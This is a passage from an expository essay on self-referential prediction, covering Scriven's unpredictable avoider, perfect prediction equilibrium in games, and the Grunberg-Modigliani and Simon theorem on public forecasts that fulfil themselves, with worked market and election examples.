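Scriven made three assumptions about a person like Ruth:

1. She can order either drink, and she chooses rationally.
2. She would gain more by surprising the psychologist than she could lose by ordering the drink she likes less. If coffee is worth 5 to her and tea 3, surprising him must be worth more than 2.
3. She knows all the information he has about her, including any scientific laws he uses, and can work out what it implies about her order before she has to place it.

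Now suppose his information implies that she will order tea, and that she really will. Ruth can work this out too, so she knows what is in the envelope, and she orders coffee. This contradicts the supposition, so the psychologist's information must imply either a false prediction or none. True information cannot imply anything false, so a psychologist who knew everything about Ruth, and shared it all with her, could not derive any prediction of her order. Scriven distinguished this case from a secret prediction, which is still a prediction even though it is withheld.

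Ruth could also toss a coin, but that would make her only as unpredictable as the coin, and Scriven wanted a result that would hold even in a world without chance. He accepted that something causes Ruth's choice and that the psychologist might be able to explain it afterwards, but he rejected the idea that if everything has a cause, everything must be predictable in principle. The argument does not depend on Ruth being human, since a programmer could easily make a computer that works out a prediction and does the opposite.

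The psychologist might reverse his prediction because he expects Ruth to defy it, but she can work out the reversal too and defy his final prediction. Like the stationmaster at Victoria, a friend who knows what the psychologist has predicted can predict Ruth's order, as long as she is not trying to fool the friend too. If the psychologist predicts tea and the friend predicts coffee, she has to let one of them be right. Scriven noted that, in general, a person can defy one fewer predictor than he has options.

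A more basic doubt is that Ruth might be able to defy ordinary predictions, but would find herself ordering tea if a psychologist who knew everything about her predicted tea. Scriven proposed a test, using the example of turning his own head left or right. In Ruth's case, the psychologist would announce a random guess and she would try to do the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. If she defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024. So she can almost certainly defy the all-knowing prediction too, at least when somebody announces it.

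### Whether both can finish calculating

When nobody announces the prediction, Ruth has to calculate it, and Scriven took for granted that she could. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that this relies on an unstated premise. They called the person in Ruth's role the *avoider*.

If the psychologist fails because he lacks data or runs out of time, his failure shows only that he was not good enough. To show that Ruth is unpredictable in principle, Scriven needs a psychologist who has all the data and laws, never makes a mistake and can do enough calculation to finish. Scriven also needs Ruth to be able to do enough calculation to repeat the psychologist's. But how much each of them has to calculate depends on how much the other calculates.

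Suppose, for simplicity, that Ruth and the psychologist each have to follow every step the other can take and then take one more. If Ruth can do 1,000 steps, the psychologist needs 1,001, but then she needs 1,002. Each could outdo any opponent whose number of steps is fixed, but no pair of numbers is large enough for both. Lewis and Richardson compared this with an arms race, in which there may be no pair of arsenals that satisfies both countries.

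If only the psychologist finishes, Ruth cannot find out his prediction, and he is right. If he does not finish, he has to guess. Scriven's conclusion requires a case in which both finish. Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that such a case exists the Compatibility Premise. They did not prove it false for every possible calculation, but they wrote that they could find no reason to accept it, and that the strange conclusion it leads to was a convincing reason to reject it. The second point may not persuade someone who finds the conclusion plausible. The first is still enough to undermine Scriven's proof, since he gave no argument for the premise.

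Lewis and Richardson also considered whether Scriven could rescue the argument by letting Ruth put off her order until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. But if Ruth can have unlimited time, so can the psychologist. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. The premise can therefore be false only if both go on calculating forever, which they did not accept as possible even in principle.

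Lewis and Richardson's objection does not refute all of Scriven's claim. They agreed that for any possible predictor there is some possible avoider whom he cannot predict, but denied that there is a single avoider whom *no* possible predictor could predict. (Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.) Their objection also does not apply to announced predictions, since Ruth does not have to calculate a prediction she is told. She chooses coffee if the psychologist announces "tea" and tea if he announces "coffee". This rule has no fixed point, so no definite prediction he announces to her can come true.

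Scriven's argument also led him to practical advice that does not depend on the Compatibility Premise. In a poker game or a limited war, a player who has secretly learned to predict his opponent should save this advantage for when much is at stake. Each time he uses it, his opponent may notice that his own choices are predictable and start choosing at random.

Holmes is an avoider like Ruth, but Morgenstern's assumptions about Holmes and Moriarty are contradictory however the two men come by their foresight. Scriven's psychologist can be wrong, so a contradiction arises only if we also require him to be right. Lewis and Richardson's objection therefore weakens Scriven's argument but not Morgenstern's. If anything, it supports Morgenstern, because it suggests why two opponents who rely on calculation might never both succeed. Morgenstern imagined Holmes and Moriarty thinking for so long that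 they never acted, which is much the same situation as that of the psychologist and Ruth with unlimited time.

### Predictions that would have been right anyway

Ruth can defy a prediction because it stays the same whatever she orders. Jean-Pierre Dupuy assumes instead that the prediction would have been different if she had ordered something else.

The assumption is familiar from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who has never been wrong puts $1 million in a closed box only if he expects you to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Some people take only the closed box because they think the predictor would have been right whatever they did, while others take both because the million is either already there or not.

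Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, applied the reasoning of those who take one box to games in which players move in turn. They looked for an outcome that the players would still bring about if they all knew it in advance. In one of their games, Peter decides whether to trust Mary, and Mary then decides whether to cooperate. We can think of Peter as a seller who may send Mary some goods before she pays:

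| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the goods | 0 | 0 |
| Peter sends the goods and Mary does not pay | −1 | 2 |
| Peter sends the goods and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game from the end. Once Mary has the goods, she does better by not paying. Peter foresees this and keeps them, so both get 0. Fourny and colleagues instead eliminate outcomes from the beginning:

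1. Suppose both know that Peter will send the goods and Mary will not pay. Peter would lose 1, so he keeps the goods and gets 0. Knowing this outcome in advance would prevent it, so they eliminate it.
2. If Peter sends the goods, the only outcome left is that Mary pays. He prefers 1 to 0, so he sends them.
3. Mary pays. She reasons that if she were going to keep her money, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not have the goods.

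The remaining outcome passes the test, because Peter has no reason to keep the goods if he knows that Mary will pay. Fourny and colleagues proved that exactly one outcome survives in every finite game of this type if players see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. They also proved that no other outcome is better for every player.

Their method leads to cooperation in some games where the usual one does not. In one such game, a referee adds a dollar to a pot at each turn, and two players alternate in choosing whether to take the pot or leave it. Under the usual method the first player takes the first dollar, but under theirs the players let the pot grow to its full size.

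They see another advantage in reasoning only about what actually happens. The usual method is to start with what a rational Mary would do once she had the goods, and conclude that rational players never get that far. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether it makes sense to assume that players are rational at points in a game that rational players would never reach.

### Holmes and Moriarty under perfect prediction

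*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extended the method to games in which players choose at the same time. We work out the payoff each player can guarantee himself, eliminate every outcome that gives either player less, and repeat the calculation with the outcomes that remain.

Sometimes this process eliminates every outcome, as in the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each gets 0, and if both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver can guarantee himself 1 by swerving, so the crash, which gives each 0, is eliminated. Once the crash is ruled out, going straight guarantees 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the remaining outcomes are eliminated too.

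In the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, the method implies that Holmes dies but not where. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs, Moriarty can guarantee himself 0 by going to Dover. This eliminates the outcome in which he stops at Canterbury and Holmes reaches the Continent, which is worth −50 to Moriarty. Catching Holmes is then the only outcome left for Moriarty at Canterbury, so he can guarantee himself 100 by stopping there. This eliminates the outcome in which he goes to Dover and Holmes escapes at Canterbury, which is worth 0 to him. Only the two outcomes in which Moriarty catches Holmes remain, and Holmes loses 100 in both, so the method cannot choose between them.

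Fourny's method assumes that players are never indifferent, and he suggests removing ties by changing the payoffs very slightly. Suppose Holmes would mind being killed at Canterbury slightly more than at Dover. He can guarantee himself the lesser loss by going to Dover, so the first round eliminates death at Canterbury. Moriarty can then no longer catch him at Canterbury and has to go to Dover. Holmes gets off at Canterbury and lives, as he does in Doyle's story. But if he would mind being killed at Dover slightly more, similar steps end with Moriarty killing him at Canterbury.

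So the method gives a single outcome once we remove the ties, but whether Holmes lives then depends on a preference too small to matter to him. When he escapes, Moriarty knows that Holmes is getting off at Canterbury and goes to Dover anyway. This is hard to accept as advice for Moriarty or as a prediction of what he would do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's odds, by contrast, barely change when the payoffs change slightly.

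### What counts as a free choice

The main objection to perfect prediction is that it changes what a free choice means. Game theorists usually assume that Mary's choice is independent of everything it cannot cause, including what Peter has already done, so he would still have sent the goods if she had decided not to pay. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021) contrasts this view with that of Dupuy and Fourny by asking what the world would have been like if someone had chosen differently. On the usual view, the past would have been exactly the same, whereas Dupuy and Fourny hold that a different past would have led to the different choice.

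Fourny and colleagues answer that Mary is still free, because she could have acted otherwise. They do not claim that her choice causes Peter's. In their view, two events can depend on each other without either causing the other, as when physicists measure a pair of entangled photons and find the results linked. Fourny's *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (2017) presents the approach as a complement to ordinary game theory for certain real situations. He also suggests that it describes honest people, who behave as if everyone could see what they were going to do.

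This answers the objection that Mary would have to change the past, but it does not show that she has a reason to pay. If Mary had gone out with an umbrella, the forecast would probably have been for rain, but she cannot prevent rain by leaving the umbrella at home. Defenders can reply that Peter's prediction, unlike the weather forecast, is about the very choice she is making. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, and Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on it.

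Ruth makes the difficulty plainer. Suppose the psychologist must announce his prediction before she orders, and the payoffs are these:

| | Ruth orders tea | Ruth orders coffee |
|---|---|---|
| He announces tea | He gets 3, Ruth gets 0 | He gets 0, Ruth gets 3 |
| He announces coffee | He gets 1, Ruth gets 2 | He gets 2, Ruth gets 1 |

Whatever he announces, Ruth does better by defying him. But he gets at least 1 by announcing coffee, so he would never announce tea if he knew that she would then order coffee. This eliminates that outcome, her best, and the only one left after he announces tea is that she orders tea, which is the best result for him. So he announces tea, and she orders it. Other payoffs lead to the same result, as long as he always prefers being right to being wrong and she always prefers to defy him.

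In Scriven's test, Ruth would order coffee. Fourny would answer that she is not rational in his sense, because she does not accept that the psychologist would have foreseen her defiance. Fourny and colleagues require only that the players believe they are perfectly predictable, whether or not they are. Ruth has no reason to believe this, and after she had defied a few announcements, the psychologist would have none either.

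## Public predictions that come true: Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon

A psychologist who tells Ruth which of two drinks she will order is always wrong, because she then chooses the other. But economists and pollsters usually forecast quantities, such as the price of wheat or a candidate's share of the vote, which can settle between two extremes. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in another paper, proved that such a forecast can come true even though people read it and react to it.

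### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The standard example of a forecast that makes itself true comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. One Wednesday its president notices a crowd of factory workers at the counters, although the factories do not pay until Saturday. The workers have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent and want their savings back. The lengthening queues frighten other depositors, and because no bank can repay everyone at once, the bank is insolvent by the end of Thursday.

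Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He complained that it creates a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof that he was right from the beginning. In a footnote he named the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because it changes people's behaviour, but he left it aside.

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes it true and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes it false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example of self-defeating predictions. If a service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

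Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a *private prediction*, which the people it concerns do not hear about, from a *public prediction*, which the forecaster announces to them. They assumed that only a public prediction can change the outcome.

This leaves out part of what Merton described. He was mainly interested in racial prejudice, and his leading case was the white trade unionists who excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of jobless black workers who could not join a union took work from employers whose own men were on strike. Merton argued that the exclusion came first, since black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries whose unions admitted black workers, though he gave no figures. The workers were reacting to being shut out and did not need to know what the unionists expected of them.

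Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, insisted that reacting to a published prediction is fundamentally different from reacting to discrimination based on a private one, and that writers on the subject had confused matters by using one term for both. The 1954 papers cover only published predictions.

### The doubt about published forecasts

A forecaster who knows that people will react to his forecast can adjust it to allow for their reaction. But people will then react to the adjusted forecast, so he has to adjust it again, and he seems to be caught in the same endless chain as Holmes and Moriarty. Morgenstern had concluded in 1928 that such reactions would make any widely accepted economic forecast fail.

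Grunberg and Modigliani asked under what conditions a public prediction comes true even though it may change the course of events. Jordan, who later found economies in which such a prediction may not exist, summarised their question similarly in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), as whether there is a prediction that would prove correct if the people making economic decisions believed it.

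Accounts differ about how the three men came to the problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reports that Simon stated the problem in his introduction and said he had learned of it from a 1944 work by Hayek. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, regards Simon's paper and Grunberg and Modigliani's as a response to the literature that followed Merton's article. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the two papers as a formal counterpoint to Morgenstern. In Simon's case, his own remark is the best evidence. It may also connect him indirectly with Morgenstern, whose 1935 article Hayek had cited in *Economics and Knowledge*, but this is a guess.

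### A market that reads the forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for a typical commodity. As in Muth's later example, producers act on the price they expect, but here their expectations depend on the published forecast. The whole model then reduces to one equation,

p = R(P),

where P is the published forecast and p is the price that results. R is the *reaction function*. A public prediction is correct if R(P) = P, so a correct public prediction is a fixed point of R.

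Suppose potato growers plant 10 tonnes for every dollar of the price per tonne that they expect. If they expect $60, they grow 600 tonnes. Buyers would pay $80 a tonne for a tiny crop, and every additional 20 tonnes lowers the price by a dollar. If the growers believe the forecast, they grow 10P tonnes, so the price is

p = 80 − 10P/20 = 80 − 0.5P.

Last year's price was $60, and without a forecast the growers expect the same again. A forecaster who knows this can calculate that the price will be 80 − 30 = $50. He will be right if he tells nobody, but if he publishes $50, the growers plant only 500 tonnes and the price is $55. If he publishes $55 instead to allow for this, the price is $52.50.

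| Published forecast | Resulting price |
|---|---|
| $60.00 | $50.00 |
| $50.00 | $55.00 |
| $55.00 | $52.50 |
| $52.50 | $53.75 |
| $53.33 | $53.33 |

Each correction overshoots by half as much as the one before, so the corrected forecasts approach $53.33. The forecaster can skip these corrections by solving P = 80 − 0.5P, which gives 1.5P = 80 and P = 53.33. If he publishes that price, the growers plant 533 tonnes and the actual price matches his forecast.

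Solving the equation also works when the chain of second guesses never settles on a price. If the growers planted 30 tonnes for every dollar they expected, the price would be 80 − 1.5P. A forecast of $30 would lead to a price of $35, a forecast of $35 to $27.50, and a forecast of $27.50 to $38.75, and the error would grow each time. Yet a forecast of $32 would come true, since 80 − 48 = 32. So an endless chain of second guesses does not prove that no forecast is right.

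The correct private prediction ($50) differs from the correct public one ($53.33) because publishing a forecast changes what growers plan for. Growers who don't see the forecast plan for $60 and are disappointed. When the forecast is public, each grower receives the price she planned for, so she has correct foresight in Hayek's sense, and the forecast has helped bring the market to equilibrium. Muth's suppliers, who understand their own market, would expect $53.33 without being told. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that Grunberg and Modigliani's work marked the start of a revolution in economic theory, and that some economists hoped it would eliminate the problem of reactions to predictions altogether.

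Growers might not fully believe the forecast. If each of them expects a price halfway between last year's $60 and the forecast, the expected price is 30 + 0.5P, and the market price is

p = 80 − 0.5(30 + 0.5P) = 65 − 0.25P.

The correct public prediction is now $52. If nobody believes the forecaster, it is $50, the same as the private prediction. If he publishes $53.33 because he wrongly assumes that producers trust him fully, and they move their expectations only halfway toward his forecast, the price will be $51.67. Palacio-Vera stresses that the correct prediction depends on how producers form their expectations, so the forecaster must know how far they will believe him.

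### An election with a published poll

Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts. Some voters may move to the candidate who is ahead (the *bandwagon effect*) and others to the one who is behind (the *underdog effect*). Researchers still disagree about how strong each effect is, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues point out in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, but Simon's argument doesn't depend on settling that question.

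Suppose a mayor is running against one opponent, and 55 per cent of voters would support her if there were no forecast or if the forecast showed a tie. Underdog voters are the stronger group. For every percentage point by which the forecast puts her above 50, she loses 0.4 points. If P is her forecast share, her actual share is

R(P) = 0.55 − 0.4(P − 0.5).

A forecast of 55 per cent would be correct if the pollster kept it private. If he publishes it, the candidate loses 0.4 points for each point the forecast puts her above 50 per cent, so she gets 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53, or 53 per cent. A published forecast P comes true if P = 0.55 − 0.4(P − 0.5). This gives 1.4P = 0.75, so the pollster has to publish about 53.6 per cent, which is lower than the figure voters gave him.

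If bandwagon voters were the stronger group, with the same numbers, the minus sign would become a plus. Publishing a forecast of 55 per cent would then produce a result of 57 per cent, and the forecast that comes true would be 58.3 per cent. If the two groups were equally strong, their effects would cancel out and the private forecast could be published unchanged.

The mayor wins with any of these forecasts, but one that was wrong enough could make her lose. In the underdog case, a forecast of 70 per cent would lower her vote by 8 points, to 47 per cent. A correct forecast can also affect an election, though here it lowers her vote by only 1.4 points.

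### Why a correct forecast has to exist

Both examples use straight lines, which makes them easy to solve, but real reactions could be far more irregular. Voters might ignore small leads, flock to a candidate with a moderate lead and desert one whose victory seems certain. In one dimension, a simple argument shows that a correct forecast still exists.

Let P be a share of the vote between 0 and 1, and suppose that R is *continuous*, meaning its graph has no jumps. The gap between outcome and forecast is D(P) = R(P) − P.

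1. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so D(0) is zero or positive.
2. If the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so D(1) is zero or negative.
3. If either gap is zero, that forecast is correct.
4. Otherwise, D starts above zero and ends below it. Because it has no jumps, it must equal zero somewhere in between, and there R(P) = P.

The last step is the intermediate value theorem from elementary calculus. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square, with the possible forecasts along the bottom and the outcomes up the side. On the diagonal, the forecast equals the outcome. Any line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal unless it leaves the square or has a break in it.

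In the mayor's election, a forecast of 0 per cent gives her 75 per cent and a forecast of 100 gives her 35, so the result minus the forecast goes from +75 points to −65 and has to cross zero on the way. Prices work the same way if they have an upper limit. In the potato market, every forecast between $0 and $80 leads to a price within that range.

Ruth's response is discontinuous because she switches from one drink to the other with nothing in between. A crowd of people as contrary as Ruth can still be predictable. Suppose 1,000 customers each want to avoid the popular drink, and a psychologist announces what share of them will order tea. Each customer has a limit, and orders coffee if the forecast for tea is above it. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a forecast of 30 per cent leads about 700 customers to order tea, but a forecast of 50 per cent leads about 500 to order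 it and so comes true. If every limit is 50 per cent, everyone orders tea when the forecast is 50 per cent or less and coffee when it is higher. The outcome then jumps from 100 per cent to zero without meeting the diagonal, so no forecast is correct.

The argument shows that at least one correct forecast exists, but there may be several. In Merton's bank example, depositors have no reason to hurry if they hear that nobody will withdraw money, but they rush to the bank if they hear that everyone will withdraw everything, so either forecast would come true. A forecaster who cares only about being right could announce either, even though the second would destroy the bank.

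### Forecasting several things at once

A forecaster may want to publish many prices together, or the vote shares of three or more candidates. There is then no single diagonal to cross, so Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, relied on a theorem in topology that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved decades earlier. The theorem concerns a set of points that is bounded, includes its own boundary, and is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid disc and a cube are examples. Brouwer showed that every continuous function that takes each point of such a set to a point of the same set has at least one fixed point.

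A common illustration uses two identical maps. If someone spreads one on a table, crumples the other without tearing it, and drops it on top so that no part hangs over the first map's edge, at least one point of the crumpled map lies directly above the same place on the flat one.

For forecasts, each point of the set is a complete list of predictions. Suppose farmers can grow wheat or barley, and will move land to whichever crop they expect to pay better. A high forecast for barley therefore makes wheat scarce and raises its price. If the published forecasts are W for wheat and B for barley, the prices might be

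wheat: 62 − 0.5W + 0.25B

barley: 48 − 0.5B + 0.25W.

If both forecasts lie between $0 and $90, so do both prices, and Brouwer's theorem applies. The correct pair is $48 for wheat and $40 for barley. The forecaster has to get both right, because if he publishes $48 for wheat but $60 for barley, farmers plant too little wheat and its price rises to $53.

Nash also used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game, including the chase, has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random.

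### What the proof assumes

The result rests on two assumptions, and a forecaster who wants to make use of it needs a third:

1. **The reaction function is continuous.** A small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Critics have objected that votes, for instance, come in whole numbers.
2. **The values are bounded.** Forecasts and outcomes stay within the same limits. Suppose that whenever the central bank publishes an inflation forecast, unions and firms add one percentage point to it to be safe. Then R(P) = P + 1. If inflation has no upper limit, no forecast can come true.
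3. **The forecaster knows the reaction function.** He has to know how people will respond to forecasts that he has never published.

According to Palacio-Vera, the first two conditions are sufficient for a correct public prediction to exist. They are not necessary, since a reaction function with a jump can still cross the diagonal elsewhere. The third does not affect whether the prediction exists, but without it the forecaster may never find it.

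Perdomo notes that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved in 1954 that a correct prediction exists, without considering how to find it efficiently. This is easy when there is only one quantity to forecast and its reaction function is known. In the potato market, the forecaster can start in the middle of the range and calculate that a forecast of $40 would lead to a price of $60, which is above the forecast. A forecast of $60 would lead to a price of $50, which is below it, so there must be a correct forecast between $40 and $60. He can keep halving the range until he is as close as he likes, all before he publishes anything. Brouwer's theorem gives no comparable method for forecasting many prices at once.

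### What the authors concluded

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the "major difficulties of predicting in the domain of social phenomena" are those of private prediction. In the potato market, for example, even a private forecaster must know how buyers respond to the size of the crop, how growers respond to the price they expect, and what price they currently expect. A public forecaster must also know how his forecast will change growers' expectations. That relationship may be hard to estimate, but estimating it is the same kind of task as estimating the others.

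This result is a good answer to the strongest form of Morgenstern's claim, since a forecast of $53.33 for potatoes provokes reactions that make it true. It does not answer his other objections. If economists have too few data and the economy is too irregular, they cannot make good private predictions, and publishing those predictions will not improve them. When Grunberg returned to the result in 1986, he claimed only that, conceptually, at least one correct prediction exists in *most* cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

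Publishing a prediction sometimes makes it easier to get right. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Underdog voters and drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. He finds that Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion holds when a group contains a significant proportion of hermits. But if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. Schelling's two friends are an example. A stationmaster who says nothing may have no way of knowing where they will both get off, since either station would suit them. If he announces over the loudspeaker that they will meet at Canterbury, they will, provided they believe him.

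## Limits of the correct public prediction

The 1954 proofs depend on people reacting gradually to a forecast. Suppose a mayor's supporters become complacent when a published forecast puts her ahead and turn out in force when it doesn't, so that she gets 45 per cent of the vote if the forecast is above 50 per cent and 55 per cent otherwise. No published forecast can then be correct, because 45 and 55 are the only possible results and forecasting either one produces the other.

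This has the same structure as the chase from Victoria Station. The forecaster is like Moriarty, because he wants his figure to match the electorate's, and the electorate behaves like Holmes. But the voters need not want to fool anybody, since each may only be deciding whether it is worth going out to vote.

The forecaster can also choose at random, as von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended for Holmes. Suppose he tosses a coin and publishes a forecast of 50 per cent if it lands heads and 50.1 per cent if tails. The mayor gets 55 per cent after heads and 45 per cent after tails. Over many such elections, the forecasts average 50.05 per cent and the results average 50 per cent, so the forecaster is almost exactly right on average.

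Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always do about this well, however abruptly people react, provided the outcomes stay within fixed limits. Such forecasts can also pass stricter tests, in which an examiner weights some forecasts more than others before averaging the errors. In the cases Perdomo works out, the weights must change smoothly with the forecast, so the examiner has to treat 50 and 50.1 almost alike. An examiner who separated them would find the result 5 points above the forecast after every heads and 5.1 points below it after every tails. The forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong, and any voter who knows how the others react can tell in which direction.

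### Votes come in whole numbers

In a real election, the reaction function changes only in small jumps because votes are whole numbers. The mathematician John Barrow criticised Simon on this ground in his book *Impossibility*, and a reviewer replied that he had missed the point. Barrow (1998) insisted in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

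Barrow is right that the theorem does not literally apply, and there may be no exactly correct forecast. In the last section's election with underdog voters, the mayor's share was 0.75 − 0.4P. With 1,000 voters, a forecast of V votes gives her 750 − 0.4V votes, dropping any fraction. No forecast is exactly right, but the best two miss by only one vote. A forecast of 535 gives her 536, and a forecast of 536 gives her 535.

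More generally, suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than *k* votes. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1,000 one vote at a time, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and changes by at most *k* + 1 at each step. So at least one of the two forecasts on either side of the zero crossing is wrong by at most (*k* + 1)/2 votes.

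For the underdog voters, *k* is 1, so some forecast is right to within one vote. For the complacent supporters, *k* is 100, because a hundred votes disappear when the forecast passes 50 per cent, and the best forecast misses by 50 votes. Counting in whole votes therefore causes little error by itself. The error can be large when a tiny change in the forecast makes many people change their behaviour at once.

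This is most likely when people care only about who is ahead. A forecaster who publishes only the winner's name has two possible forecasts. If the news that the mayor will win makes her lose, and the news that she will lose makes her win, neither forecast can be correct, just as the psychologist cannot correctly tell Ruth what she will drink. Nor can the forecaster be nearly right, since a forecast of the winner is either true or false.

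He might do better by publishing a probability. Suppose that as the mayor's published chance of winning rises from 0 to 100 per cent, her expected share of the vote falls steadily from 55 to 45 per cent, and that chance events such as the weather are as likely to help her as to hurt her. If he publishes a chance of 50 per cent, her expected share is 50 per cent, and so is her chance of winning. The forecast is correct, but nobody can use it to pick the likelier winner.

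Barrow wanted to explain why Simon's result seemed to contradict arguments by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay against predictions of this kind. The two sides may be discussing different kinds of prediction. A psychologist can correctly announce what share of a varied crowd will order tea, even though nobody can correctly announce Ruth's order to her.

Other critics have complained that Simon tried to establish a fact about the world by mathematics alone, and that his proof was unnecessary because published election forecasts have come true before. But Simon proved only what follows if voters react gradually, and whether they do is an empirical question. The successful forecasts do not show that the proof was unnecessary, because they may have occurred in elections where few people paid attention to the polls.

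The dispute went on for decades. Henshel (1995) used social psychology to criticize the theorem in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, and Simon (1997) published *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* in the same journal, the *Journal of Socio-Economics*. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, judge that the theorem has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but add that some authors, such as Henshel, consider gradual reactions so unlike real social life that the theorem rarely applies. This objection is better than Barrow's, which relies on votes being whole numbers, because it concerns how people behave.

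### More than one correct forecast

Even when people react gradually, several forecasts may be correct. Suppose 30 per cent of voters always support the mayor and another 30 per cent always support her opponent. The remaining 40 per cent like to back a winner. Each of them votes for the mayor if the published forecast of her vote is above a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 40 to 60 per cent. A forecast of 55 per cent is above three-quarters of the limits, so the mayor gets 30 + 0.75 × 40 = 60 per cent.

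| Published forecast | Mayor's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% |

A forecast of 30, 50 or 70 per cent for the mayor would come true if published. A pollster who knows this can decide the election and still be exactly right, by publishing 70 if he prefers the mayor or 30 if he prefers her opponent. He can then cite his accuracy as evidence that he only measured public opinion, like the man in Merton's story who started the rumour about the bank.

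The forecast of 50 per cent is correct but unstable, because a one-point mistake can turn a tie into a landslide. Suppose the pollster publishes 51 by mistake. The mayor would then get 52, so he corrects his forecast to 52, which would give her 54. Further corrections take him to 54, 58, 66 and finally 70.

There cannot be two correct forecasts if reactions are weak enough. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses worlds in which the outcomes of any two forecasts lie closer together than the forecasts themselves. Two correct forecasts would violate this condition, because their outcomes would be exactly as far apart as the forecasts. The condition holds in the underdog election, where a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by only 0.4 points. It fails among the voters who like a winner, because a one-point change moves the result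 by two points in the middle of the range.

A forecaster may have several correct forecasts to choose from, some more useful than others. Suppose a school tells each pupil how likely he is to pass an exam. Pupils who hear a figure above 50 per cent gain confidence and pass, those who hear a lower one give up and fail, and those who hear exactly 50 pass half the time. If the school tells everyone 50 per cent, half of them pass, so its forecasts are accurate as probabilities. But they don't show which pupils will pass, and the school could have told everyone 100 per cent and been right about every pupil. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass all his tests of correctness and still have an average squared error as large as that of the worst rule in the group he compares them with.

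### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster needs to know how people will react to a forecast to find a correct one, and Palacio-Vera considers this requirement stringent. He points out that markets are attractive in large part because they might use resources efficiently without any public authority having to collect so much information.

A mistaken public forecast can do harm if people believe it. Palacio-Vera reports that in 1964 the economist K. W. Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to farm markets in which supply responds to price with a delay. Rothschild found that if the market is stable and the public forecast is perfect, the price swings shrink until the price reaches equilibrium. But if the forecast is imperfect and people believe it even partly, the price never reaches equilibrium.

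The potato market from the last section suggests why. Growers who always expect last year's price bring the price steadily closer to $53.33. Suppose instead that an expert publishes a forecast of $51 every year and the growers believe him. They plant 510 tonnes, and the price is $54.50 every year. If they only half believe him, and expect a price midway between his forecast and last year's price, it settles at $53.80. In both cases he prevents the market from reaching the equilibrium it would have approached without him.

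But an expert who is wrong by $3.50 every year should eventually notice, and he can improve his forecasts by trial and error without knowing the reaction function. In the version of the market where growers respond strongly and the price is 80 − 1.5P, full corrections made his error grow each time, but smaller corrections work. If he publishes $30 and the price is $35, he can move a quarter of the way, to $31.25. The price is then about $33.13, and another quarter step takes him to $31.72, close to the correct $32.

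Perdomo's method is a more general kind of trial and error. The forecaster publishes a forecast for one case, sees what happens, and adjusts his forecasting rule before the next case. After *n* cases he has used *n* rules, and for each new case he picks one of them at random. The guaranteed upper limit on his average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so he needs four times as many cases to halve it. A hospital that predicts heart disease for thousands of patients could collect enough cases, provided that new patients react to predictions much as earlier ones did. A pollster would have more difficulty, because elections are years apart and the electorate changes between them.

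Palacio-Vera describes a situation in which the forecaster needs to know much less. Imagine commuters who choose every morning between a bridge and a tunnel and want to avoid the crowd, which makes them "hermits" in his terms. Each of them takes the bridge unless he expects too many others to take it, and their limits range evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If they all expect 30 per cent to take the bridge, 70 per cent take it. What happens next depends on how they revise their expectations:

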